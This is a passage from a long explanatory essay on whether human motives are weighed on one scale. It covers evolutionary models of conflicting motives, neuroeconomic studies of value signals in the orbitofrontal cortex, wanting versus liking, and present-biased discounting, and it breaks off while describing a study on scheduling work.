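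David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz go further in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2022). They argue that the dispute mixes two levels of description. The intentional level describes what a person believes, wants and can control, and at this level some processes feel automatic. The functional level describes the mechanisms that produce all of this, including the feeling of control. Fodor's idea of isolation makes sense at the first level. At the second, every mechanism does some job, so calling one modular and another non-modular adds nothing. Ilie and Jaeggi accept much of this but keep the term "modularity", and they report Pietraszewski and Wertz's view that specialisation comes in degrees.

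Their objection applies to a common way of talking about temptation. Someone who says "my hunger module beat me" is contrasting a mechanism with a whole person, as if the person were not made of mechanisms too. But the case for several motives can be made without the word "module". It requires only that the brain has systems that respond to different information and that it is limited in how well it can combine their outputs.

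### Conflict in a brain with a single purpose

Natural selection need not remove inner conflict, even though such conflict looks wasteful. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) showed mathematically that when a decision-making system has one overall purpose and natural physiological limits, the best system within those limits can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This can happen even though selection acts only on the whole system.

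An invented example shows how limited storage in the brain can produce several motives. An animal finds food worth 1 to 10 points of reproductive success, next to a danger that would take away 1 to 10 points. In whole numbers, there are 100 combinations. Storing the right act for each one would take 100 entries, but suppose the brain has room for only 20, plus a simple way to compare two signals. It can use ten entries for a feeding circuit that turns the sight of food into a push forwards, with a strength from 1 to 10, and ten for a fear circuit that turns signs of danger into a push backwards. If the animal follows the stronger push, it acts correctly in all 100 cases, since either act is equally good in a tie. But the feeding circuit pushes forwards however great the danger is, so an animal controlled by that circuit alone would soon die. The two circuits oppose each other at every meal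 because neither has room to represent what the other responds to.

From outside, this animal's preferences look consistent, because every choice fits the utility function "food minus danger". It makes mistakes when the two problems interact. A starving animal, for instance, ought to accept almost any risk to eat, but a fear circuit with no information about starvation will sometimes stop it. Extra connections would fix this, but if the energy and tissue they need would reduce the animal's number of offspring more than the mistakes do, the mistakes will persist.

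Conflict between motives is separate from inconsistency in choices. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) quantifies the difference with a model that compares two kinds of decision-maker. In the unitary kind, all the parts are connected, so a harmful mutation anywhere makes behaviour worse. In the modular kind, two advisory parts each propose an action, and a third part carries out whichever proposal is closer to its own standard. A mutation that damages one advisory part may then have no effect, because the other can still propose the right action.

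In a stable environment, the modular population always grows faster than the unitary one in the long run, even if its brains don't use less energy. When the environment fluctuates, it grows faster only if it can detect the changes precisely enough; otherwise the unitary one does. In a numerical example with a stable environment, the two advisers disagreed in 63% of the population, but nearly everyone acted optimally. When the environment switched back and forth every generation, the advisers disagreed in 78%, and between 45% and 90% of each generation chose an action that was wrong for current conditions. Bisin and Iantchev argue that the population gains from this variety because some members are already suited to the next change.

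The percentages come from an example designed to be easy to solve, in which individuals live for one period and can carry at most four harmful mutations. The two advisers also work on the same problem, so one of them is closer to a backup than to a rival motive such as fear or hunger. The model is therefore a good argument for having backups, but a weaker one for the particular conflict between the evening's plan and the midnight episode.

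*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that models competing needs more closely, using small artificial agents. The agents moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each of four places. Each agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, near a target of 5 while all of them slowly drained. One design used a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the combined shortfall. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for one level only. Each smaller network's reward was the drop in its squared shortfall, so going from 3 below target to 2 below gave 5 points, while going from 1 below to the target gave 1. The agent added the four networks' scores for each possible move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both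 designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The single network needed a carefully chosen period of random exploration at the start. The four networks did as well or better with almost none, apparently because pursuing each need took the agent to places it would not have visited for the others. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single network then failed to keep the other three levels steady and showed no clear recovery, while the four networks performed much as before. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) also found, in a larger set of simulations, that the modular design coped better as the number of needs grew. The modular agents still added their networks' scores together before moving, though, so the results support learning about each need separately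 more than they support letting the needs compete for control.

### Genes from mothers and genes from fathers

Livnat and Pippenger found conflict in a system with a single purpose, and a body's genes may not even share one. Tooby and Cosmides note that sexual reproduction created the potential for conflict within the genome, and the biologist David Haig has developed this idea for genes inherited from different parents.

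A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread if rB > C, where r is the probability that the relative carries a copy through shared descent, B is the number of offspring the relative gains, and C is the number the helper loses. For half-siblings who share a mother but have unrelated fathers, r is 1/2 for a gene from the mother and 0 for a gene from the father. If the helper loses one offspring and the half-sibling gains three, selection on the gene from the mother favours helping (1.5 > 1), while selection on the gene from the father opposes it (0 < 1). A gene that acts the same way whichever parent it came from has an average r of 1/4, so selection on it also opposes helping (0.75 < 1).

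Most genes act the same way whichever parent they came from. Haig's theory applies to a small number of mammalian genes, called imprinted genes, that are active only when inherited from the mother or only when inherited from the father. The clearest evidence concerns growth in the womb. In mice, the father's copy of a gene called Igf2 makes the fetus grow larger, which takes more of the mother's resources, and the mother's copy of another gene limits this effect. Imprinted genes may also affect behaviour. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack the working paternal copies of several genes on chromosome 15, suckle weakly, as expected if those copies normally increase a baby's demands on its mother.

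Haig has suggested that such genes also contribute to conflicts within adult minds. This is possible, but a severe disorder in infants is weak evidence for everyday conflict in healthy adults. The theory also mainly predicts conflict over how much to take from relatives and how much to give them, so it does little to explain conflicts over sleep.

### The case for one utility function

The economist Arthur Robson starts from nearly the same premises and reaches a different conclusion. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), he compares evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner can't foresee each day's conditions, and the manager doesn't know the long-run consequences of what happens. Evolution doesn't actually plan, but it faces a similar problem because fixed responses fail whenever the situation is new. An animal does better if it inherits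 values for outcomes, such as how good various foods are, and learns for itself where to find them.

Robson also argues that scoring options is economical. To choose between any two of 100 possible meals, a brain could store the right choice for each of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, or it could store 100 scores and always take the meal with the higher one. He also draws a comparison with the chess program Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of a game and so scored each position based on the pieces left and their arrangement. Food and sex have a similar role in his theory. They are worth pursuing because they have tended to lead to offspring, which are too rare to serve as a guide.

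In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers an individual who must choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. He proves that a simple rule using a utility function derived from the expected rate of offspring adapts quickly to any odds. He also proves that any rule that achieves the evolutionary optimum for all possible odds must choose as if it had that utility function.

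Limited resources therefore support both sides, since they can favour two narrow circuits over one large table and a list of scores over a list of pairs. The two arguments overlap, because the circuits in the invented example worked only with their pushes on the same scale, from 1 to 10. If each circuit had its own scale, comparing their pushes would be meaningless, and the animal would sometimes run from small dangers and ignore large ones. The two sides disagree about whether selection produced a common scale and kept it accurate across all the motives, which is partly a question about brains.

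Robson's result applies only to an individual who faces the same kind of gamble many times, where outcomes affect the number of offspring in a single way. Robson and Robalino show that selection need not produce the average-utility preferences of von Neumann and Morgenstern when people share the same luck. Suppose everyone in an asexual population has either one or three surviving offspring, with equal chances. If each person's luck is separate, a large population doubles each generation and so quadruples in two. If everyone has a good or bad year together, two typical generations, one good and one bad, multiply the population by 1 × 3 = 3. Selection should therefore make people more averse to shared risks than to private ones, even when the odds for each person are the same. Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects more broadly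 that Robson leaves out ideas from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

Even if Robson is right, the utility function he defends covers things such as food and sex, with trade-offs between them that suited ancestral life. A person whose preferences fit that function perfectly could still make themselves ill by overeating.

### When a circle is the best choice

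A single goal can also produce choices that look inconsistent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that some options take longer to deal with than others.

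The numbers below are invented, but they show how such a circle can arise. No other food is around, and the animal can eat only one thing at a time.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1 |

If the animal is offered A and B, it will lose whichever it leaves, so it takes A. The same is true of B and C, so it takes B. If it is offered A and C, it should start with C, because A will still be there three minutes later and it can eat both. That gives it 16 units of energy, compared with only 9 if it starts with A.

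An observer who recorded only the first item eaten would see a circular preference, while one who recorded "C and then A" would see a preference for more food. McNamara and his colleagues also found that adding an inferior option can change which of the others is best, for a similar reason. Circular choices alone are therefore not evidence of several motives, and a helper who "corrected" this animal's choices would leave it with less to eat.

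### Values as learned habits

These arguments all assume that selection shaped the motives themselves. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that selection mostly shaped the learning process. In their view, genes can link a reward to a simple signal such as sugar on the tongue, but not easily to an idea such as a friend's good opinion, because that idea forms during life and the genome doesn't specify where in the brain it will end up.

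Values then grow out of reward. When a baby tastes juice, its brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before, and the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. After many such episodes, the child has a disposition to seek juice, which is strongest in situations like the ones where it formed. Pope and Turner call these dispositions shards. They are sophisticated habits that can influence plans as well as movements. An adult has many shards, and different surroundings activate different ones. This would explain why someone who would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them may feel little urge to give the price of the shoes to a distant charity.

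The theory predicts the same broad pattern as Kurzban's, that what a person wants depends on which parts of the mind are active, but it differs on where those parts come from. If selection built the motives directly, the main conflicts should be similar in everyone, but if people learn them, the conflicts should depend on personal history. Someone who has never watched television at night, for example, should then feel no pull towards it at midnight. Both accounts could be partly true. Newborns accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones, which is consistent with both theories, and Ilie and Jaeggi, who write from the evolutionary side, agree that a mechanism common to the species takes a different form in each person as it develops. Motives like jealousy or the desire for status are harder cases. The situations that trigger them are complicated, and the theories differ on how much of the response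 a child must learn.

### Where to expect conflict

Evolutionary theory is most useful for predicting where a person's wants are likely to clash. Clashes are likely when an act serves one evolved need at the expense of another, as when getting food means approaching danger. They are also likely when modern life has separated a cue from the benefit that used to come with it, as cheap sugar has done with sweetness. The theory gives no reason to expect inner conflict over a choice such as tea or coffee.

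The evolutionary argument is much less informative about how badly motives clash. In Bisin and Iantchev's stable population, most members had internal conflict, but it almost never showed in their behaviour. In their fluctuating population, there was plenty of conflict both within members and in how they behaved. Nobody has measured which population real people resemble. The number of motives is just as uncertain, because it depends on how finely we divide the problems our ancestors faced.

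A motive's origin is also no reason to follow it. Selection may have favoured both the craving for sugar and the ability to plan a diet because each helped some ancestors have more children, but few people today would accept that as a reason to side with either.

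## Whether competing motives are weighed on one scale in the brain

A person can have many motives and still have one utility function, as long as something weighs those motives consistently. Suppose a sandwich is worth one point for each point of the person's hunger, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a nap is always worth 4. At one o'clock their hunger is 7, so they choose the sandwich. At two, after eating, their hunger is 1, so they choose the nap. Their ranking has reversed, but the same function produced both choices because hunger is one of its inputs. Economists call this state-dependent utility. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) deny that people have any universal scale of value, but even they see nothing mysterious in someone wanting sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry.

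A person's preferences are really inconsistent if the rates at which they trade one thing for another conflict while their state stays the same. For example, a person at a given level of hunger might be willing to swap a sandwich for 20 minutes' rest, or the rest for the sandwich, and to pay $6 for the rest. On a single scale, the sandwich must then be worth $6 to them too. If they would sell it for $3, they could pay $6 for the rest, swap the rest for a sandwich and sell the sandwich, ending up $3 poorer with nothing to show for it. An observer must also be able to measure the person's state separately from their choices, for example by hours since the last meal. Otherwise, any apparent inconsistency could be explained as a change in state.

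### Experiments that activate a motive

If natural selection built separate systems for different problems, each system might make decisions in its own way. Li, Kenrick and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations* by studying loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. They argued that caution about losses helps a person in danger, but that ancestral men competing for mates did better by taking risks.

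In the first experiment, 170 heterosexual students read an 800-word story. One version described a romantic day with an attractive stranger, and the other a search for a household item. The students then imagined being in the middle of the ranking among their peers on seven aspects of life, such as safety and popularity. For each aspect, they said how much they would pay to rise and how much to avoid falling, up to $1,000 each time. Men who had read the romantic story would pay slightly more for a gain than to avoid an equal loss. Women's answers did not change significantly. Two more experiments, with 113 and 211 students, found the same pattern when students answered how happy or unhappy people would be to gain or lose money. In the last, some students instead read about being alone at night as an intruder approached the bedroom, and both sexes became more loss averse.

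These experiments were small. The third divided 77 men among six conditions, about 13 in each. In 2015 David Shanks and colleagues published eight attempts to replicate findings about romantic stories and pictures, and Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) notes that none gave a significant result. One of the eight, with 650 people and a plan registered in advance, repeated Li and colleagues' work. According to Shanks and Vadillo (2019), in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, the 222 people who got the romantic treatment were no less loss averse than the 222 in the control group, whatever their age or sex. The experiment detected loss aversion overall, so its measure was not simply too crude.

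Two members of the original team, with other colleagues, replied that the replications had used the wrong kinds of participant and that Shanks's review had selected results unfairly. They assembled a broader set of 144 results from the same 15 articles. When Shanks and Vadillo corrected that set for journals' tendency to publish successes, the average effect halved, from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.12. With an effect that small, a random person who had read the romantic story would differ in the predicted direction from a random person who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Shanks and Vadillo acknowledge one successful preregistered study by another group, and Dolan (2025), in *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women*, reports newer work in which romantic cues made men more reluctant to abandon a bad investment.

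A short story therefore seems to change people's financial attitudes very little, if at all. The intruder result comes from a single small experiment of the same type, so it deserves caution too. Even if it replicated perfectly, it would not show that preferences are incoherent, because "looking for a partner" could be a state in the utility function, just as hunger is. The evidence that bodily needs have such effects is much stronger. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes how neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, respond less to the smell that signals a particular juice once the animal has drunk its fill of it.

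### The common-currency hypothesis

Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, have looked for such a scale in the brain. The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain converts very different options into amounts of one quantity and then compares the amounts. This goes further than economists' claim that people choose as if they maximised a utility function.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and worked out each animal's exchange rate from its choices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Some neurons responded to this value. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes three groups of cells that such studies have found: one tracks the value of a particular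 offer, one the value of the chosen option, and one which option the animal has chosen. A cell in the second group would fire equally whether the monkey chose one drop of grape or three of apple.

In a second study, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found cells whose response to a juice stayed the same whatever the alternative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) connects this to transitivity by noting that if steak has the same value beside salmon as beside lobster, a diner's preferences among the three cannot form a circle.

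Most of the evidence from humans comes from brain scans that measure blood flow. MindBlog's *Where our brain computes value* (2009) summarises a study in which people made real purchasing decisions about food, other goods and gambles. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the middle of the forehead, rose with the value each person placed on all three. *The root of all value*, a meta-analysis by Levy and Glimcher (2012), identified part of the same region as the main area that represents value on a common scale. That scale may also cover information. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, studied how humans and monkeys seek news about uncertain rewards even when it brings them no objective benefit. Both species combined the appeal of knowing with the appeal of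 the reward according to very similar principles.

Each scanner measurement pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, so a spot that responds to both food and money could contain separate cells for each. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* notes that overlapping activity is consistent with a common scale but does not prove one. It adds that better rewards also attract more attention, so the activity could reflect attention rather than value. Punishments can separate the two explanations, since a severe punishment attracts attention but has low value. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, argue that an apparently single choice signal can be an artefact of several signals.

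Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex is a better test of its role in choice than observing its activity. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices by stimulating the region electrically. By contrast, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the inner part of the region in rats had no effect on choice. *Hot Off the Press* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, describes an experiment on the outer part, which animals needed to work out a preference between goods for the first time but not to act on an established one. The brain may weigh unfamiliar options on a common scale and handle familiar ones in some less demanding way.

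### Money now and money later

The best-known dispute over whether the brain has one scale or several concerned delayed payments. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) scanned people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Regions including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Regions towards the sides and back of the brain responded regardless of the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

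Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, designed a more direct test. One option was always $20 immediately, and only the delayed payment varied, so any change in brain activity between choices had to come from the delayed payment. Activity in McClure's first group of regions rose and fell with the value that each person put on the delayed payment, as estimated from their choices, which should not have happened if those regions responded only to immediate rewards. As the delay grew, this activity dropped more steeply in impatient people than in patient people.

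Kable and Glimcher's result also suggests a simple explanation of the earlier one. Most people value money today more than the same money in a month, so a region that tracks value will be more active when money today is on offer. This makes a separate valuation system for immediate rewards unlikely, but something outside the scale may still affect the choice. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the left prefrontal cortex. People then took immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive the options were did not change. Recordings from monkeys also suggest that choices can depart from valuations. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that animals sometimes failed to choose the offer with the highest value, as measured from their neural activity, and that some biases arose after the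 comparison. These findings are a problem for revealed preference because it infers values from choices.

### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes values. They use "value" to mean a number that belongs to an option by itself, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when necessary. But nobody needs one to choose between an orange and a car, since a very thirsty person takes the orange and a person with somewhere to go takes the car. When options are more alike, people often use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider location only if the rents are close.

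Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings from monkeys. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This activity looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Most cells in the region have no relation to value, and some respond less as value rises. In an experiment with only a few juices, cells that only signal which juice is offered could produce this mixture by chance. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition, in which the response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should match the response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it.

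They propose instead that brains learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens whatever turns out better than expected may end up always taking the third action, so that its probabilities of taking the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but it has lost the information that the second action was twice as good as the first.

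An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) shows how this could mislead an observer. People learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two other options lost money less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned "choose this one" and applied it to a comparison where it no longer held. Palminteri and colleagues instead proposed that people learn how good an option is relative to the others in its group. On that account each option does have a value, but values from different groups are not on the same scale, so an observer faces much the same problem.

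Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that learners of this kind still need a common scale while they are learning. To strengthen the actions that bring more reward, the brain has to add up food, safety and everything else into one total. This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but it is little help to anyone who sees only the finished choices, because the total may not be detectable from them.

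Sripada also considers what happens when two systems disagree. Suppose deliberate planning scores option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit favours B without scoring either option. The brain has no habit scores to compare with the planning scores, but it could compare how accurate, fast and effortless each system has been in the past and follow the better one. Experiments on planning and habit give this idea some support, though Sripada calls the evidence "certainly not decisive". If the idea is right, a person could choose B out of habit even when A is much better, because following the habit has usually worked well.

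The part of Sripada's reply that matters most for coherence is that a common scale can itself produce inconsistent choices. Suppose an employer picks job candidate A, who has the better personality, half the time, and B, who has the better work ethic, the other half. A third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, then applies. B is still picked about half the time, while A and S are each picked about a quarter of the time. In one successful model, the employer's attention wanders between personality and work ethic, and each candidate's advantages add up on a single scale until one total reaches a threshold. Only B's total grows when attention is on work ethic, but A's and S's both grow when it is on personality, so they split the choices A would otherwise have won. The logit formula behind reward models can't reproduce this. It gives A and B equal scores because they were picked equally often,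 and if S has the same score as A, it predicts that each candidate will be picked a third of the time.

Walasek and Brown reject the idea of a single scale. They imagine two applicants for a university post. One has an h-index (a measure of how often a researcher's papers are cited) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has 40 and 7. In their view, nothing can determine whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, so the panel must go by one standard or count the standards on which each applicant is better. That seems too strong, because most panels would choose the better teacher if the first applicant's h-index were 41, and many would change their minds if it were 100. Those panels would be trading research against teaching, even if they had no firm answer for the cases in between.

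### Wanting and liking

Even if the brain weighs all motives on one scale, that scale may not measure enjoyment. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that the "subjective value" of a food in this research means what a person chooses, not how pleasant they consciously find it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the late 1980s that the two depend on partly different brain systems, which they call "wanting" and "liking".

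Berridge and Robinson needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how much an animal ate. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so an experimenter can put a drop of liquid in a rat's mouth and film its face. The researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips at sugar as much as before, and they could still learn to dislike a taste that had made them ill.

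Raising dopamine increased wanting but, again, had little effect on liking. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions, but showed no more facial signs of liking when they tasted it. Stimulating opioid receptors at a few small sites in the brain does increase the lip-licking.

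A rat's facial reaction may not correspond to conscious pleasure, since rats produce it even when surgery has disconnected most of the brain above the brainstem. People can report what they feel, and when Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) lowered dopamine in cocaine users through their diet, the drug caused less craving but as much euphoria. But Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine, and less after taking one that blocks it. Grabenhorst and Rolls, in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, also conclude that neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex represent expected value and experienced pleasure on a common scale. The animal experiments show clearly that wanting can change without liking, but how often this happens in everyday human life is much less certain.

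Addiction is the hardest case. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system over-respond to things associated with the drug, such as a familiar street or a syringe. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended. The older idea that addicts take drugs to relieve withdrawal does not explain such relapses well. Direct evidence for the over-response is stronger in animals than in humans.

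An addicted person's choices can also be consistent. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated past consumption as a state, like hunger, that makes the next dose more valuable. Someone whose choices fitted their model would have a well-defined utility function. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the option with the highest utility could be something the person barely enjoys.

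An assistant that learns only from choices has the same difficulty with the late-night viewer, whose viewing record would look much the same if they had stopped enjoying the series weeks ago. Asking them the next day how much they enjoyed it would provide some of the missing information. But enjoyment is not always the right target either, since people knowingly choose things they expect to be unpleasant, such as sitting with a dying friend, and would not want an assistant to steer them towards something more fun.

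## Choices that reverse as a reward comes closer

On Sunday afternoon, the late-night viewer would rather sleep on Monday night than watch another episode, but at midnight on Monday they prefer the episode. Many economists think the viewer would change their mind even if Monday went exactly as expected, because people give extra weight to a pleasure once it is available immediately. A bad day might also explain the change.

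### Three discounting curves

To discount a reward is to give it less weight the longer it takes to arrive. In the exponential model, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937 and economists still treat as standard, a reward that would be worth A today is worth

A·δᴰ

when it is D days away, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Every day of waiting removes the same fraction of the value. If δ is 0.7, then 80 today beats 100 tomorrow, which is worth only 70. Seen from a month ahead, both amounts shrink to almost nothing, but they shrink by the same factor, so the 80 still leads by 8 to 7. A person who discounts like this can be extremely impatient and never abandon a plan.

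If the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only curve under which choices never reverse as the rewards come closer. Choices between rewards a day apart stay the same at every distance only if the weight on a reward D+1 days away is always the same fraction, δ, of the weight on one D days away. Multiplying by δ for each day of delay gives a weight of δᴰ.

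Psychologists who studied impatience in animals and people found that value usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. Hyperbolic discounting describes this with the formula

A / (1 + kD),

where a higher k means more impatience. With k at 0.5 a day, 100 tomorrow is worth about 67, so 80 today wins. With a month added to both, the 80 is worth 5.0 and the 100 is worth 6.1, so the larger reward wins.

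Economists more often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson made popular in 1997. It keeps the exponential curve but multiplies everything after the present by one extra number, β:

U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is the utility the person gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what they get later. A β below 1 represents present bias, which is extra weight on whatever happens now. If β is 0.7 and δ is 1, so there is no further discounting, the person prefers 80 now to 100 tomorrow, because the 100 is worth only 70 to them today. When the same choice is a month away, both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 56 and 70, and the person prefers the 100. They therefore plan to wait for the 100, but take the 80 when the day comes.

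### Planners, doers and successive selves

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled this kind of conflict as a management problem. In their model, a person consists of a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a series of doers, each of whom is in charge for one period and cares only about that period. The planner can influence a doer through incentives, such as guilt about overspending, or limit the doer's options, as when an employer pays part of a salary straight into a pension. Because the planner and doers are only roles, the model can be useful even if the brain has no separate system for valuing immediate rewards, as the later scanning studies suggest.

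The psychiatrist George Ainslie replaces the planner with a succession of selves that rank options differently. None is permanently in charge, and each has to bargain with later ones, mainly through precedent. If the viewer expects that staying up tonight will mean staying up tomorrow too, tonight's choice becomes a choice between two series of nights. In the example with β at 0.7, linking today's choice to just the next one makes waiting the better option, because giving in both times is worth 80 + 56 = 136, while waiting both times is worth 70 + 70 = 140.

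The bargain holds only while the person believes in the link. Excuses like "Just this once, because it's my birthday" make it easy to break, and a person who is good at finding exceptions will soon have no rule left. Ainslie also thought that rules could become too strong, so that someone keeps to a diet or a budget long after it has stopped helping them. Thaler and Shefrin's planner is defined as serving the person's long-term interests, but Ainslie's rules may not serve them, and this difference matters for deciding which desire should count.

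How well people cope also depends on whether they expect the reversal. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) called people who expect to follow their plans naive, and people who correctly predict their own present bias sophisticated. Suppose a tax form would take 10 units of effort on Monday, 13 on Tuesday, 17 on Wednesday and 22 on Thursday, the last possible day, and β is 0.7. On Monday, Tuesday's 13 feels like 9.1, so a naive person waits, expecting to do the form on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Wednesday's 17 feels like 11.9, so they wait again. On Wednesday, Thursday's 22 feels like 15.4, so they wait until Thursday, when the form takes the full 22 units.

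A sophisticated person with the same β works backwards. They know they would put the form off on Wednesday, so on Tuesday they are choosing between doing it that day and doing it on Thursday. Thursday feels worse (15.4) than Tuesday (13), so they do it on Tuesday. They still put it off on Monday, because knowing about the bias reduces the harm it does but doesn't remove the bias.

### Snacks

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy like a Mars bar or crisps. A week later they brought plenty of every snack and asked people what they wanted, without mentioning the earlier choice. Of the 99 who had chosen fruit in advance, about 70 took something unhealthy. Only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

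The two snacks would arrive at the same moment, so neither was the sooner reward. The idea is that a chocolate bar gives most of its pleasure at once and has its drawbacks later, while an apple is less enjoyable now but better in the long run. A week ahead, all these effects are in the future and β applies to them equally, but at the moment of eating β reduces only the long-run effects.

Changes in hunger do not fully explain these reversals. Read and van Leeuwen approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them at which of those times they would get the snack. Hunger at the time of choosing did distort people's plans. Among those who would get their snack after lunch, 44% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who chose while full. But people also reversed their choices when their hunger was about the same on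 both occasions. Of the 37 people who chose fruit just after lunch, to be eaten after lunch on another day, 62% changed their minds. A utility function with hunger as an input cannot explain that, because the input had hardly changed.

Something unmeasured might also have changed. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how people with stable preferences could produce the Amsterdam result. Suppose that on any given day each person has a 20% chance of having eaten far too much, in which case fruit is better for them by 5 points. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is better by 1 point. A week ahead, they don't know which sort of day it will be, so they ask for fruit, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points. On the day, 80% of them switch because they have learned that they haven't overeaten. Strack and Taubinsky prove that,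 for a wide class of preferences, an experiment of this type rules out stable preferences only if people always reverse.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate β from such data, but it seems less likely to be the full explanation. It needs a rare but intense craving for apples, and a similar coincidence wherever people switch to the more immediate pleasure. It also fits poorly with choices over a few minutes. *Time Preferences*, a set of university lecture slides, reports an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people preferred juice now to twice as much juice in five minutes. The share fell to 30% when both options were delayed by another 20 minutes.

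### Work and money

Most measurements of present bias have used money, which is convenient but a poor measure of when people want to enjoy things, because they can save $20 they receive today or spend $20 they already have while they wait for a payment. People may also take the early payment because they doubt that the experimenter will send the later one.

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) avoided these problems by asking people to schedule boring work. Over seven weeks, participants at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and played fragments of Tetris. In week 1 they divided the tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, so that putting off one task might mean doing 1.5 later or only half of one. In week 2, with some of the work due that day, they divided the tasks again. The computer then picked one choice from either week to be carried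 out. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in week 7, so their choices affected their work schedule but not their pay.

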